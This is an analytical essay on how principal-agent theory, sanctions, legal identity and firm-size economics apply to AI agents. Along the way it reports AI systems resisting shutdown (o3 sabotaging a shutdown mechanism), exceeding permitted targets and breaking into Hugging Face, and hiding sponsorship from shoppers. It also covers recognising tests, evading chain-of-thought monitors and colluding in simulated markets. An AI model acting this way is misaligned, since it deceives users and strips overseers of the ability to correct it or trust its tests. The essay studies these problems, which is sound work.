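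Human agents use shared expectations to fill gaps in their instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a person who asks an agent to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, an agent who chooses UPS is probably acting within implied authority, the freedom to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. People therefore have reason to fill gaps sensibly, because they usually know what the principal would want and may have to pay if they ignore it.

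AI agents don't bear the consequences of their mistakes, so they have to rely on knowing what people want. Riedl and Desai note that training models to follow instructions makes them better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. This is harder when the usual expectation no longer holds. They mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An agent can usually assume that a shopper wants the best price, but after an outbreak of bird flu, it has to decide whether the shopper would rather pay far too much or go without eggs.

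Within companies, people also rely on informal understandings that nobody could enforce in court, which economists call relational contracts. These depend on future dealings between the parties, which most instances of a model don't have. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that understand norms well enough to fill gaps as people do, and whether agents would need some form of money or record-keeping to sustain such understandings among themselves.

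Instructions always leave gaps, for AI agents as for employees, because whoever writes them has limited foresight. More capable agents may make the problem worse, since they can find more courses of action that the writer didn't consider. Shared norms are the usual remedy, but they work for AI agents only to the extent that developers build them in.

A principal can find gaps in an AI agent's instructions by running the agent many times before giving it any money, whereas an employer usually discovers them after the employee has acted. A retailer could give the same instruction to a hundred copies of an agent in a simulated shop. If three of them sold goods that the shop didn't have, the retailer would know that the instruction needed another sentence.

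### An agent with four principals

So far we have assumed that the principal is one person with one set of wishes. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent rarely has such a principal. One company trains the model and another may host it. A developer adds tools and instructions that the user can't see, and the user says what they want done. All four influence what the agent does, and their interests often differ.

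People sometimes serve several principals too. A trustee, for instance, may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Kolt notes that an agent can often proceed if every principal gives informed consent, but he says getting this would be highly impractical, if not impossible, for an AI agent with millions of users.

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. The agent buys the more expensive one because the company that runs it has an arrangement with that seller, and the user never learns of the better offer. A human broker might do the same for a commission, and the client could respond by offering better terms. The AI agent receives no commission that the user could outbid, and the user's complaint is really against the company.

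Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others of 23 language models that recommended products to shoppers. Most of the models favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They didn't lie outright, but they left out information and presented the choices selectively.

A 2023 experiment by Phelps and Rebecca Ranson suggests that openness can affect whom an agent serves. They told an agent that it represented Shell Oil and asked it to help a customer who preferred electric cars. The agent chose a petrol-driven Porsche when only Shell would see its explanation, but was more likely to choose an electric Tesla when the customer would see the explanation. The models they used are now very old and current ones may behave differently, but the test would be easy to repeat on current models.

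People who aren't principals can also take control of an AI agent. The agent reads emails, web pages and its owner's instructions as one stream of text, and has no certain way to tell who wrote what. Cheong and colleagues report that agents in one study disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after a stranger described the request as urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before giving a stranger access to files, but gave access without doing so. A disloyal employee who did this would probably have taken a bribe, whereas the AI agents gained nothing. The remedy is therefore to make agents better at recognising their owner's instructions and to restrict which files they can reach.

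### Retraining and testing in place of pay

A developer has an advantage over an ordinary employer because it can retrain an agent instead of paying it to act against its inclinations. In the bonus example, an owner who could reduce the agent's cost of effort from 1 to 0.1 would need to offer a bonus of only 0.25.

Retraining used to require a lot of skilled human work, but this is changing. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that retrains other models with little human help. The agent reduced faults such as political bias and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

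In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten kinds of failure, including deception. For each, AI agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results, and tried again. The agents aimed to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving its general abilities. To check whether the best methods had done more than teach the model to pass those tests, Chen and colleagues tried them on a test the agents hadn't used and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

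The methods passed all of these checks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started with 60 points out of 100, the automated researchers would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers to 68. Giving the agents ideas from experienced researchers at the start didn't improve their results.

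This is strong evidence that developers can train away a fault once they know how to measure it. The qualifier "well-characterized" in the title matters, though, because a company can't ask its automated researchers to raise a score on a test that nobody has written. The faults that do the most damage may be ones that nobody expected. For example, Anthropic says in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

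Retraining can also have the broad side effects that Anthropic warns of. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. The model then gave bad advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. A developer who retrains an agent to correct one kind of disloyalty therefore has to test it again for others.

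The developer's other main advantage is that it can give the same test to a thousand copies of an agent. An employer could not put one person through the same week of probation that many times, and the person would remember the earlier weeks. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without misbehaving, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000.

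OpenAI used testing of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models a difficult or impossible task and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the improvement is large, and bonuses are unlikely to change a workforce that much in a few months.

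These results are reliable only if an agent behaves in tests as it does at work. In September 2025 Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents would be unable to tell a laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that some models recognised when they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to behave deceptively.

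Tests become much less reliable even if an agent recognises only some of them. Suppose the agent that misbehaves in 1% of its real tasks recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1 test in 1,000, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row rises from 1 in 23,000 to about 37%. If it recognises every test, the developer learns nothing by running more of them. Employees also behave better when they know that someone is watching, but an employer can watch them at work for years. A developer may release a new model after a few weeks of testing and run many copies of it from the first day.

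### Can the principal see inside?

A developer who suspects that a model recognises its tests can look at how the model reached its decisions. Current models usually write out reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Kolt lists this, along with automatic records of everything agents do, among the features that make AI agents easier to observe than people. The owner in the bonus example had to pay 2.5 because the owner couldn't see effort. With a complete record of an AI agent's actions, an owner could see whether it had made an effort.

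People can have a record of what an agent did without being able to understand it. Kolt warns that monitoring AI agents will be expensive when the agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that people often delegate tasks because they lack the skill to judge the work. He considers AI monitors promising, but they can have the same faults as the agents they watch.

An agent's aims are harder to observe than its actions. Rauba and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can read them, but working out from them what the model is computing is very difficult. An agent may invent its explanation of a decision after making it. The chain of thought is the most useful evidence available because the model writes it before acting, but it is useful only as long as it reflects the model's real reasons.

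OpenAI's latest model has made this evidence less dependable. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect problems by reading the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a conclusion based largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to do so. It has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

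A model that never exceeds its permissions in tests may have learned to respect them, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Overseers can sometimes tell which by reading the model's reasoning, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in 2025. If that reasoning becomes harder to read, developers will have less reason to trust the model's test results.

The conclusion that a principal can't see inside its agent holds for an AI agent's aims, but not for its actions, as long as the principal keeps records and has some way to examine them. Developers know more about an AI agent's aims than an employer knows about an employee's, but not enough to rely on, and the newest evidence suggests that these aims may be getting harder to discern.

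For most users, the conclusion still holds in both respects. Someone who uses an AI agent to book a flight can't inspect its weights, run a thousand copies of it or read the instructions its developer added. They know about as much about the agent as a client knows about a broker, and they can learn more only if the companies choose to disclose it or the law requires them to.

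## Can an AI agent be punished, sued or shunned as a person or company can?

A client who can't tell whether a broker is honest still has some protection, because a dishonest broker may lose a lawsuit, a licence or their reputation. These threats work even when nobody knows the broker's real aims, so they would be very useful against AI agents if AI agents responded to them too.

A threat deters an act when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain. The actor must also care about the loss and be unable to escape it. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10 that nobody can later take back, and a cheat has a one-half chance of being caught. The loss has to exceed 20. A fine of 100 is enough to deter a person or company that will still exist when the fine is due, since the expected loss is 50.

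Suppose an AI agent gains 10 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 100. The fine doesn't deter an instance that will end before anyone notices the cheating, because its expected loss is zero. Nor does it deter an entity that holds only 15 in assets. The entity can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 7.5, less than the gain of 10. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Raising the fine to 1,000 would change nothing, but raising the chance of getting caught above two thirds would deter the entity.

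Sanctions can have purposes besides deterrence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, mentions satisfying people's sense of justice, taking a faulty system out of use, and giving it feedback from which it can learn. Taking a system out of use works whether or not it values anything, but only after it has done some harm.

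### Fines in a simulated market

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that developers can't rely on training alone, because a capable model may acquire aims nobody intended and behave well only while someone is testing it. They would change the agents' surroundings so that obeying the rules is the best option for the agents, whatever their aims. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Their design starts from the same condition, that an agent must do better by obeying the rules than by breaking them, and treats the extra profit from collusion as the gain from breaking them.

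In the experiment, language models ran two competing firms. In each round, both firms decided how much to make of two products, and the more they made in total, the lower the price fell. Each firm's goal, set in the prompt, was to maximise its long-run profit. In earlier work by Lin and others, firms in this position divided the market without exchanging messages. Each concentrated on the product it could make more cheaply and left the other largely to its rival, so customers faced something close to two monopolies.

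Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, a simple program checked publicly available figures for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits for the round, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a persistent offender from the market. A firm could regain good standing by diversifying its production.

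Each condition had 90 runs, split equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more each firm specialised in and dominated one product than economic theory predicts for competing firms.

| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
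|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written rules alone | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Written rules had little effect on average and sometimes increased it. The rules raised the collusion score from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, but lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 when both ran on Grok. Pairing different models made no clear difference.

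The threat of sanctions didn't prevent most firms from starting to collude. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs. Much of the improvement probably came from firms that changed their behavior after a warning or a fine.

Fines may not explain the whole result, either. Firms in the sanctions condition also received a notice every round that gave both firms' standing and advised them to diversify. Nobody tested the advice without the fines. The program also monitored the same features that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could have learned to keep those figures low while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

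The more important limit is that the experiment supplied everything deterrence needs. Each firm was told to care about profit and had profits to lose. It couldn't leave the market, come back under another name or move its money to a copy. The results are fairly good evidence that language models respond to penalties under those conditions, but AI agents in the real economy may be able to escape penalties in all three of these ways.

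### Copies, deletions and backups

Ten copies of an agent can collect the gain from cheating ten times. Investigators may also struggle to work out which copy did what. In the story of the home network, an investigator who blamed one of the eighteen Claude instances at random would be right one time in eighteen. But copies that get the same opportunity are likely to make the same choice, which makes it harder for their owner to avoid an investigation. If ten copies all cheat, and each has an independent one-half chance of getting caught, the chance that all ten escape is less than one in a thousand.

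How well a sanction deters an agent depends on which other agents share its goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own money to Betty so that no court can seize it. To deter the twins, a court has to punish the one who misbehaved if their goals are separate, and both if they share a goal.

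Some evidence suggests that the existence of other copies affects how models respond to shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. These models date from 2025 and may have been reacting to the dramatic wording. Still, if a model treats its copies as a form of survival, threatening to delete one instance will have less effect on it.

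Deletion also lets an agent avoid punishment while losing almost nothing. For a person, dying to escape a fine would be far worse than paying it. But an instance that was going to end with its task anyway loses nothing by being deleted, and the evidence may disappear with it.

Restoring an agent from a backup can undo a punishment. If a court orders an operator to erase an agent's memory or retrain it, anyone who saved the earlier version can start it again. An agent that expects this has less reason to fear the order. But backups could also help investigators, who could restart an agent from the moment before an offence and put it in the same situation a hundred times, as developers do when they test an agent. A rule that made operators keep saved states and activity records for a period would therefore increase the chance of catching a cheat.

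Punishing a short-lived instance of an AI agent does not deter wrongdoing, but punishment can still work when it targets something that lasts, such as an owner, a bank account or a supply of computing time.

### Names that are costly to replace

People can also punish a cheat without a court, by refusing to deal with them again. This works only if the cheat can't easily come back under a new identity.

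Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when online marketplaces were new. If people can change names at will, any newcomer might be a cheat who has just abandoned an old name. Friedman and Resnick showed that people can still cooperate a good deal, but only if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have earned some trust. No other arrangement does much better while people can change names at will.

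In the earlier example, suppose a newcomer goes through a trial period of 30 jobs, earning 1 less per job than an established trader. Losing a good name then costs 30. With a one-half chance of exposure, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter a cheat who would gain 10. If the trial period lasts only 15 jobs, the expected loss is 7.5 and cheating pays. The drawback is that honest newcomers must go through the trial period too.

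Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce this waste. A community can charge an entry fee, or a trusted body can issue each person one name that they can't replace, without revealing who they are. The second is hard to apply to AI agents, because it isn't clear what should count as one agent. (Jan Kulveit's comparison with a grove of aspens raised the same difficulty.) An entry fee is more promising, because a thousand copies would have to pay a thousand fees. A waiting period by itself would be a poor substitute, since all the copies can wait at the same time.

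When new names are easy to create, one party can also pose as a crowd. The computer scientist John Douceur called this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He showed that a network with no central authority to verify identities can't prevent the attack, except under unrealistic assumptions about its members' resources. An agent with a hundred names can praise itself, outvote its critics and warn customers away from an honest rival. Shunning depends on people knowing who behaved badly, so it works poorly when the offender can write most of the reviews.

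People find it difficult to replace their bodies and relationships, but an AI agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues say that such agents lack "identity friction" and conclude that institutions must recreate it artificially.

Even a name that is expensive to replace may not be a reliable guide to how an AI agent will behave. A person's good track record helps predict their behavior because habits change slowly, but an AI agent's operator can keep its name and replace the model overnight, perhaps with a cheaper one. Companies with new owners sometimes trade on an old reputation in the same way. A public record of which weights and instructions an agent uses would help, since customers could then check the agent again after a major change.

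### A company run by AI agents

An unsatisfied customer needs someone to sue, and a victim who was never a customer may need this even more. Arbel and colleagues argue that courts will need two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each of an agent's actions to a human who is responsible for it, and banks establish something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another by grouping models and instances that pursue the same goals.

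Thin identity is enough when a human could have prevented the harm. But the owner may be dead, abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful owner can't review every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. A court may hold Wal-Mart liable for poor supervision, but it would be absurd if nobody could punish the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped. They think the law must give AI agents reasons of their own to behave.

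Their solution is the AI-run company mentioned earlier, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its human owners. Whichever agent held the company's master key, a secret code that proves its authority, could act for the company and give other agents narrower permissions. One instance might be allowed to inspect a network's settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission electronically and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday. The company would be responsible for everything any agent did with its credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.

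The register provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone having to discover what the agents want, because almost any goal requires money and computing time. An AI manager that wastes its company's resources can't achieve much, and one that loses them all can't run. A manager therefore has an incentive to share full control only with agents whose goals match its own. Suppose the manager is a Claude instance instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, and another instance, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The manager might let it book a car to the airport and nothing else. A manager whose goal was to be the one that helps the user would hesitate to trust even an exact copy of itself.

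Some managers will misjudge other agents, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to remove the companies where this happens. If two agents with conflicting goals both gain control of a company, each will hurry to spend the assets before the other does. The company then runs out of money and computing time and closes. The surviving companies should be those that consistently pursue a single set of goals, and fines can influence these companies.

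This cleverly avoids a hard problem, but a consistent goal isn't necessarily a good one. In Chassang's simulation, for example, the farms stopped sending beer to humans. A-corps could become just as single-minded, and their incentive to avoid harming people would depend on the likelihood and size of a penalty. Selection also works only after companies fail, which may harm customers or bystanders.

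The scheme should help by making copying more costly, since a new copy would need a share of the company's assets, leaving less for the original. A copy that escaped would have no account, and Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing time to prefer customers they could sue. But an agent may not have to buy its computing time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got access to another company's computers without permission and without paying.

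Arbel and colleagues don't expect people to adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't check its credentials beforehand, and criminals often prefer partners they can't identify. Arbel and colleagues therefore want governments to require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check that they have. A milder version of the requirement would apply only to risky fields such as finance and health care.

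One objection to the proposal is that it treats AI agents too much like people. Penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AI agents may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that for penalties to work, an agent only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, since it will then tend to avoid whatever gets in the way. The market experiments support this reply, at least for agents instructed to make a profit.

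Another objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well, and that owning a company would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least monitor and confiscate a registered company's assets. They also argue that a lawful way to get rich would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that benefited from the legal order would have a reason to defend it.

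These replies are more convincing for moderate gains than for very large ones. If a company has assets of 100 and an even chance of being caught, the threat of losing everything deters it only from acts that would gain it less than 50. An AI system that could take control of a government would gain far more than that, and if it succeeded, nobody would be left to punish it.

The last objection is that A-corps might become so rich that people lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They also expect voters to be able to keep A-corps out of critical sectors. This assumes that governments will still answer to voters even when AI managers that never die run some of the richest companies in the country.

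### Ships, companies and agents without owners

Leibo and colleagues start with an AI agent that has no owner, the case the A-corp is least able to handle. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They doubt that a law requiring every agent to have an owner would prevent this, because owners die and some hide behind anonymous companies.

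Leibo and colleagues suggest treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A court could then hold an AI agent liable without anyone deciding whether it was conscious or should have a vote. Under maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can already arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its core software.

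A court can seize an agent's money about as effectively as it can arrest a ship, since the agent can't spend what the court has taken. Seizing the software is less effective, because the agent may still be running from another copy of its weights elsewhere, whereas a ship under arrest in Rotterdam can't carry cargo to Singapore. Courts would do better to seize things that only one party can use at a time, such as funds, servers and domain names.

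The two proposals are compatible. Arbel and colleagues offer a way to register agents whose owners obey the law, while Leibo and colleagues are more concerned with agents that nobody claims. Both would give a court something to sanction without settling whether AI agents are persons in any deeper sense. Of the two, only Arbel and colleagues claim that legal status would give an agent coherent goals, which is the more speculative part of their proposal.

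Comparing AI agents with companies is more useful than comparing them with people. One person can't merge with another, split in two or live for three hundred years, so the rules for punishing people don't cover these cases. Companies do all three, so company law has developed several tools that could apply to AI agents.

Registration gives a company a name and address that don't depend on who works there. It also takes some time and money, which adds a little of the friction that AI agents lack.

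Successor liability makes some debts follow a business when it changes form. When two companies merge, the one that survives normally takes on the debts of both. In the United States, a company that merely buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts, but courts make exceptions if the buyer is really the same business under a new name, or if the sale was meant to cheat creditors. Leibo and colleagues call a company created to escape debts this way a "phoenix company". If a fined AI agent starts a copy of itself and gives it the customers and the money, a similar rule could make the copy owe the fine.

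Capital requirements deal with the entity that has only 15 to lose. Arbel and colleagues would let the owners of an A-corp risk only what they had invested, as shareholders usually do, although courts could make them pay more if they had left the company with too little money. Requiring the money in advance would be safer. Leibo and colleagues propose that an AI agent should need registered capital or insurance before it could do business. Their model is the *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave in ancient Rome could trade with, which also capped the owner's liability. In the example, a deposit of more than 20 would be enough, as long as the owner couldn't withdraw it before a court ruled.

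The analogy with companies is also weak because an A-corp would have human owners but no human managers. Fines deter ordinary companies because their managers and owners have money, careers and sometimes their freedom to lose. In an A-corp, nobody making the daily decisions would fear prison. A fine would work well if the owners were attentive and could replace or retrain the agents. Otherwise, deterrence would depend on the AI managers protecting the company's resources, and so far the evidence that they would do so comes from simulations.

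The deposit also has to grow with the harm an agent could do. A regulator could set a sensible figure for an agent that books flights. For an agent that could disable a power grid, the deposit might be more than any owner could afford, and the gain from disabling the grid might not be financial. In such cases, restricting what the agent can access would protect people better than the threat of a fine.

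## Does size slow down organisations of AI agents as it slows down human ones?

A fine or deposit that restrains a small company may have little effect on a huge one, so it matters how large a company run by AI agents could grow. Human firms eventually stop growing, even though size has advantages such as spreading the cost of a design over more sales. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a doctoral thesis from 2002, reports that no American business at the time had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy.

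Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when people could buy whatever they need, including labour, on the market. He answered that using the market is costly, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee follows instructions within certain limits. But organising people is also costly, and the cost rises as a firm takes on more, because its managers have more to attend to and get worse at putting people and machines where they are most useful. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

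### Losing control layer by layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, explained why the cost of organising rises as a firm grows. A manager can direct only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more layers of managers, and instructions and reports have to pass through all of them. He compared this to experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies.

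Suppose an instruction goes through six hand-overs on its way down a firm, and each preserves 90% of what the person above intended. Only 53% (0.9⁶) of the original intention reaches the bottom. If each hand-over preserved 99%, the figure would be 94%.

Suppose a worker's output is worth 2 if it is exactly what the top manager intended, and each worker costs 1.25, including a share of the managers' pay. If each hand-over preserves 90% of the value, workers four hand-overs from the top produce 1.31 each, and the firm makes a profit. With a fifth hand-over they produce 1.18, and the firm loses money on each. If each manager directs ten people, the firm should stop at 10,000 workers. At 99%, it could keep adding layers until it had 46 hand-overs, though there aren't enough people in the world to fill them. In a model like this, a modest improvement in communication effectively removes this limit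 on size, so something else, such as a shortage of customers, has to stop the firm growing.

Disloyalty makes control loss worse, but Williamson held that control loss would exist even if subordinates' objectives matched their superiors' perfectly (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). He reasoned that messages get garbled on the way, and that a top manager already working at full capacity can learn about a new department only by learning less about the old ones.

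AI agents can avoid much of the garbling that occurs when instructions pass through layers of management. A central agent can send the exact text of an instruction to every agent in the firm, so even if it is vague, it doesn't get vaguer with each layer. Each agent can read it in seconds. Human managers can also email everyone, but few employees have time to read everything that concerns them.

The limit on how much the central agent can take in is harder to remove. If a thousand agents each write 5,000 words a day, it has five million words to read. It can split the reading among copies of itself, but then it has to rely on their summaries, which amounts to adding another layer of management.

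van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the problem also gets worse with time. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, so the next answers are less useful. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions. This happened only after they assumed that distortion grows disproportionately as a boss's requests lose touch with reality. An earlier version without that assumption produced no collapse, so the result is better evidence that such a spiral is possible than that it is inevitable.

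### The case for giant AI firms

AI safety writer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove most of the costs that keep firms small. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any work that people can. Employees have aims of their own, so firms spend a lot on monitoring, bargaining and office politics. They also bear agency costs because they can't fully observe how hard employees work. A company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to the same chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs.

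Such companies could also gain by merging. Suppose one monopoly makes an engine for 10 and sells it to another for 60. The buyer has no reason to use the engine for anything worth less than 60. If the two merged, one department could supply the engine to another at its cost of 10, and the company could use it for anything worth more than that. Human firms give up some of these gains because the merged company would be too hard to run. Considering efficiency alone, Wei Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

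Dwarkesh imagines how such a firm would work in the essay he gives a 25% chance of being roughly right. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally follow the work of 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI Sundar could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and conduct every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar, which could simulate regulators' response to a takeover before the company attempted it.

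An AI firm could also reproduce, which ordinary companies do badly. Dwarkesh quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answers that they consist of people, who aren't interchangeable and can't be copied. An AI firm could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

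In support, Dwarkesh cites Coase's argument that firms grow when organising becomes cheaper. But Coase pointed out in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. If the telephone helped firms deal with suppliers more than it helped managers direct their staff, it would make firms smaller. AI agents that compare offers and draft contracts would make markets cheaper to use as well, and it isn't clear which effect will be larger.

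Dwarkesh expects firms to become much larger, but he doesn't think a single firm will necessarily take over the economy. A firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. Without rivals, a firm might not find out that its plans had stopped working.

### What shared goals don't solve

Most of the savings that Wei Dai describes come from ending conflicts of interest. In the comments on his post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this would leave the problem of dispersed information. Shah said that when he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Even perfectly loyal agents might need a lot of resources to explain the whole plan to one another.

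Wei Dai answered that a huge firm wouldn't need to explain it. Robin Hanson had described companies whose divisions operate almost as separate firms, while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitors might become inefficient without anyone noticing, but came to think conflicts of interest are the larger cost today. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also said that agents with identical values may still coordinate poorly.

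Hanson's divisions are a more modest prospect than mega-Sundar, and a more plausible one. They would let a firm become very large, but mostly by not running it as one mind. The firm would need less internal bargaining, while the details of each business would stay within its division.

A loyal agent also has to deal with people and agents who aren't loyal to the same principal. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI agent understands its task and really tries to do it. He imagines a car manufacturer that uses the agent to choose a new component. The agent needs to know how the component would affect production, but a worker may hide how much time the component saves, and people whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence it. The agent might also draft a 20,000-page contract with a supplier that covers every contingency,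 but somebody has to sign it and may be liable for terms that no human could read.

Bryan expects firms and laws to adapt, but slowly. A farmer in 1885 could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a car for the trip to market. Tractors and electric water pumps mattered far more, but they needed new implements, mechanics and power grids. If Bryan is right, the organisations around AI firms may hold them back for years, whatever the firms' own limit turns out to be.

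### Merging two goals into one

Companies whose agents have different goals might remove the conflict more radically, by merging the agents into one. Wei Dai suggests in an earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AI agents could do this by combining their goals.

Suppose one agent values three options, A, B and C, at 1, 0 and 0.7, and another values them at 0, 1 and 0.7. If they fight over the decision and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5. A merged agent that adds their values would value A and B at 1 each and C at 1.4. It would pick C, which gives each original agent 0.7.

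Agents of unequal strength can also gain from merging. If the first agent would win 80% of fights, it expects 0.8 from fighting and won't accept a guarantee of C. But the merged agent could pick A with a probability of 0.4 and C otherwise. That would be worth 0.82 to the stronger agent and 0.42 to the weaker, which could expect only 0.2 from a fight.

The advantage of a merger over a contract is that neither side can break it later, because the original agents no longer exist, but this also makes the terms very important. If the first agent claimed to value A at 2, the merged agent would choose A and the second agent would get nothing. An agent that can copy itself might also merge only some of its resources and leave a copy outside with the rest. So each agent needs to verify what the other wants and check that it has handed over all its resources.

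Hanson proposed that people could live safely alongside much more capable robots if both relied on the same laws. Wei Dai concludes that if AI agents can keep the peace by merging, they won't need those laws among themselves, and people will lose that protection. Wei Dai also infers that an agent people can shut down or change probably can't merge with one that nobody can correct. If the merged agent kept the off switch, the first agent's overseers could thwart the second agent's goals, and if it didn't, the overseers would lose the control they wanted. Correctable agents would then miss the gains from merging and be less competitive, which would give developers a reason to make their agents harder to correct.

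A correctable agent could still make ordinary agreements, though its partners would allow for the chance that its overseers cancel them. In the example, suppose the second agent gets 0.5 from fighting, 0.7 from an agreement on C that lasts, and nothing from one that the first agent's overseers cancel. It should accept the agreement if the chance of cancellation is below about 29%. Overseers who seldom intervene, and say in advance when they would, therefore give up fewer of these gains.

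There are also good reasons to doubt that AI agents will merge their goals soon. The example gives each agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Current models have no such explicit rule, so it isn't obvious that they could merge their goals more easily than people. Two agents might instead train a successor on examples they both approve of, but training can have effects neither agent wanted. Wei Dai's argument about giant firms avoids this difficulty, because copies that are all loyal to one person have no separate goals to merge.

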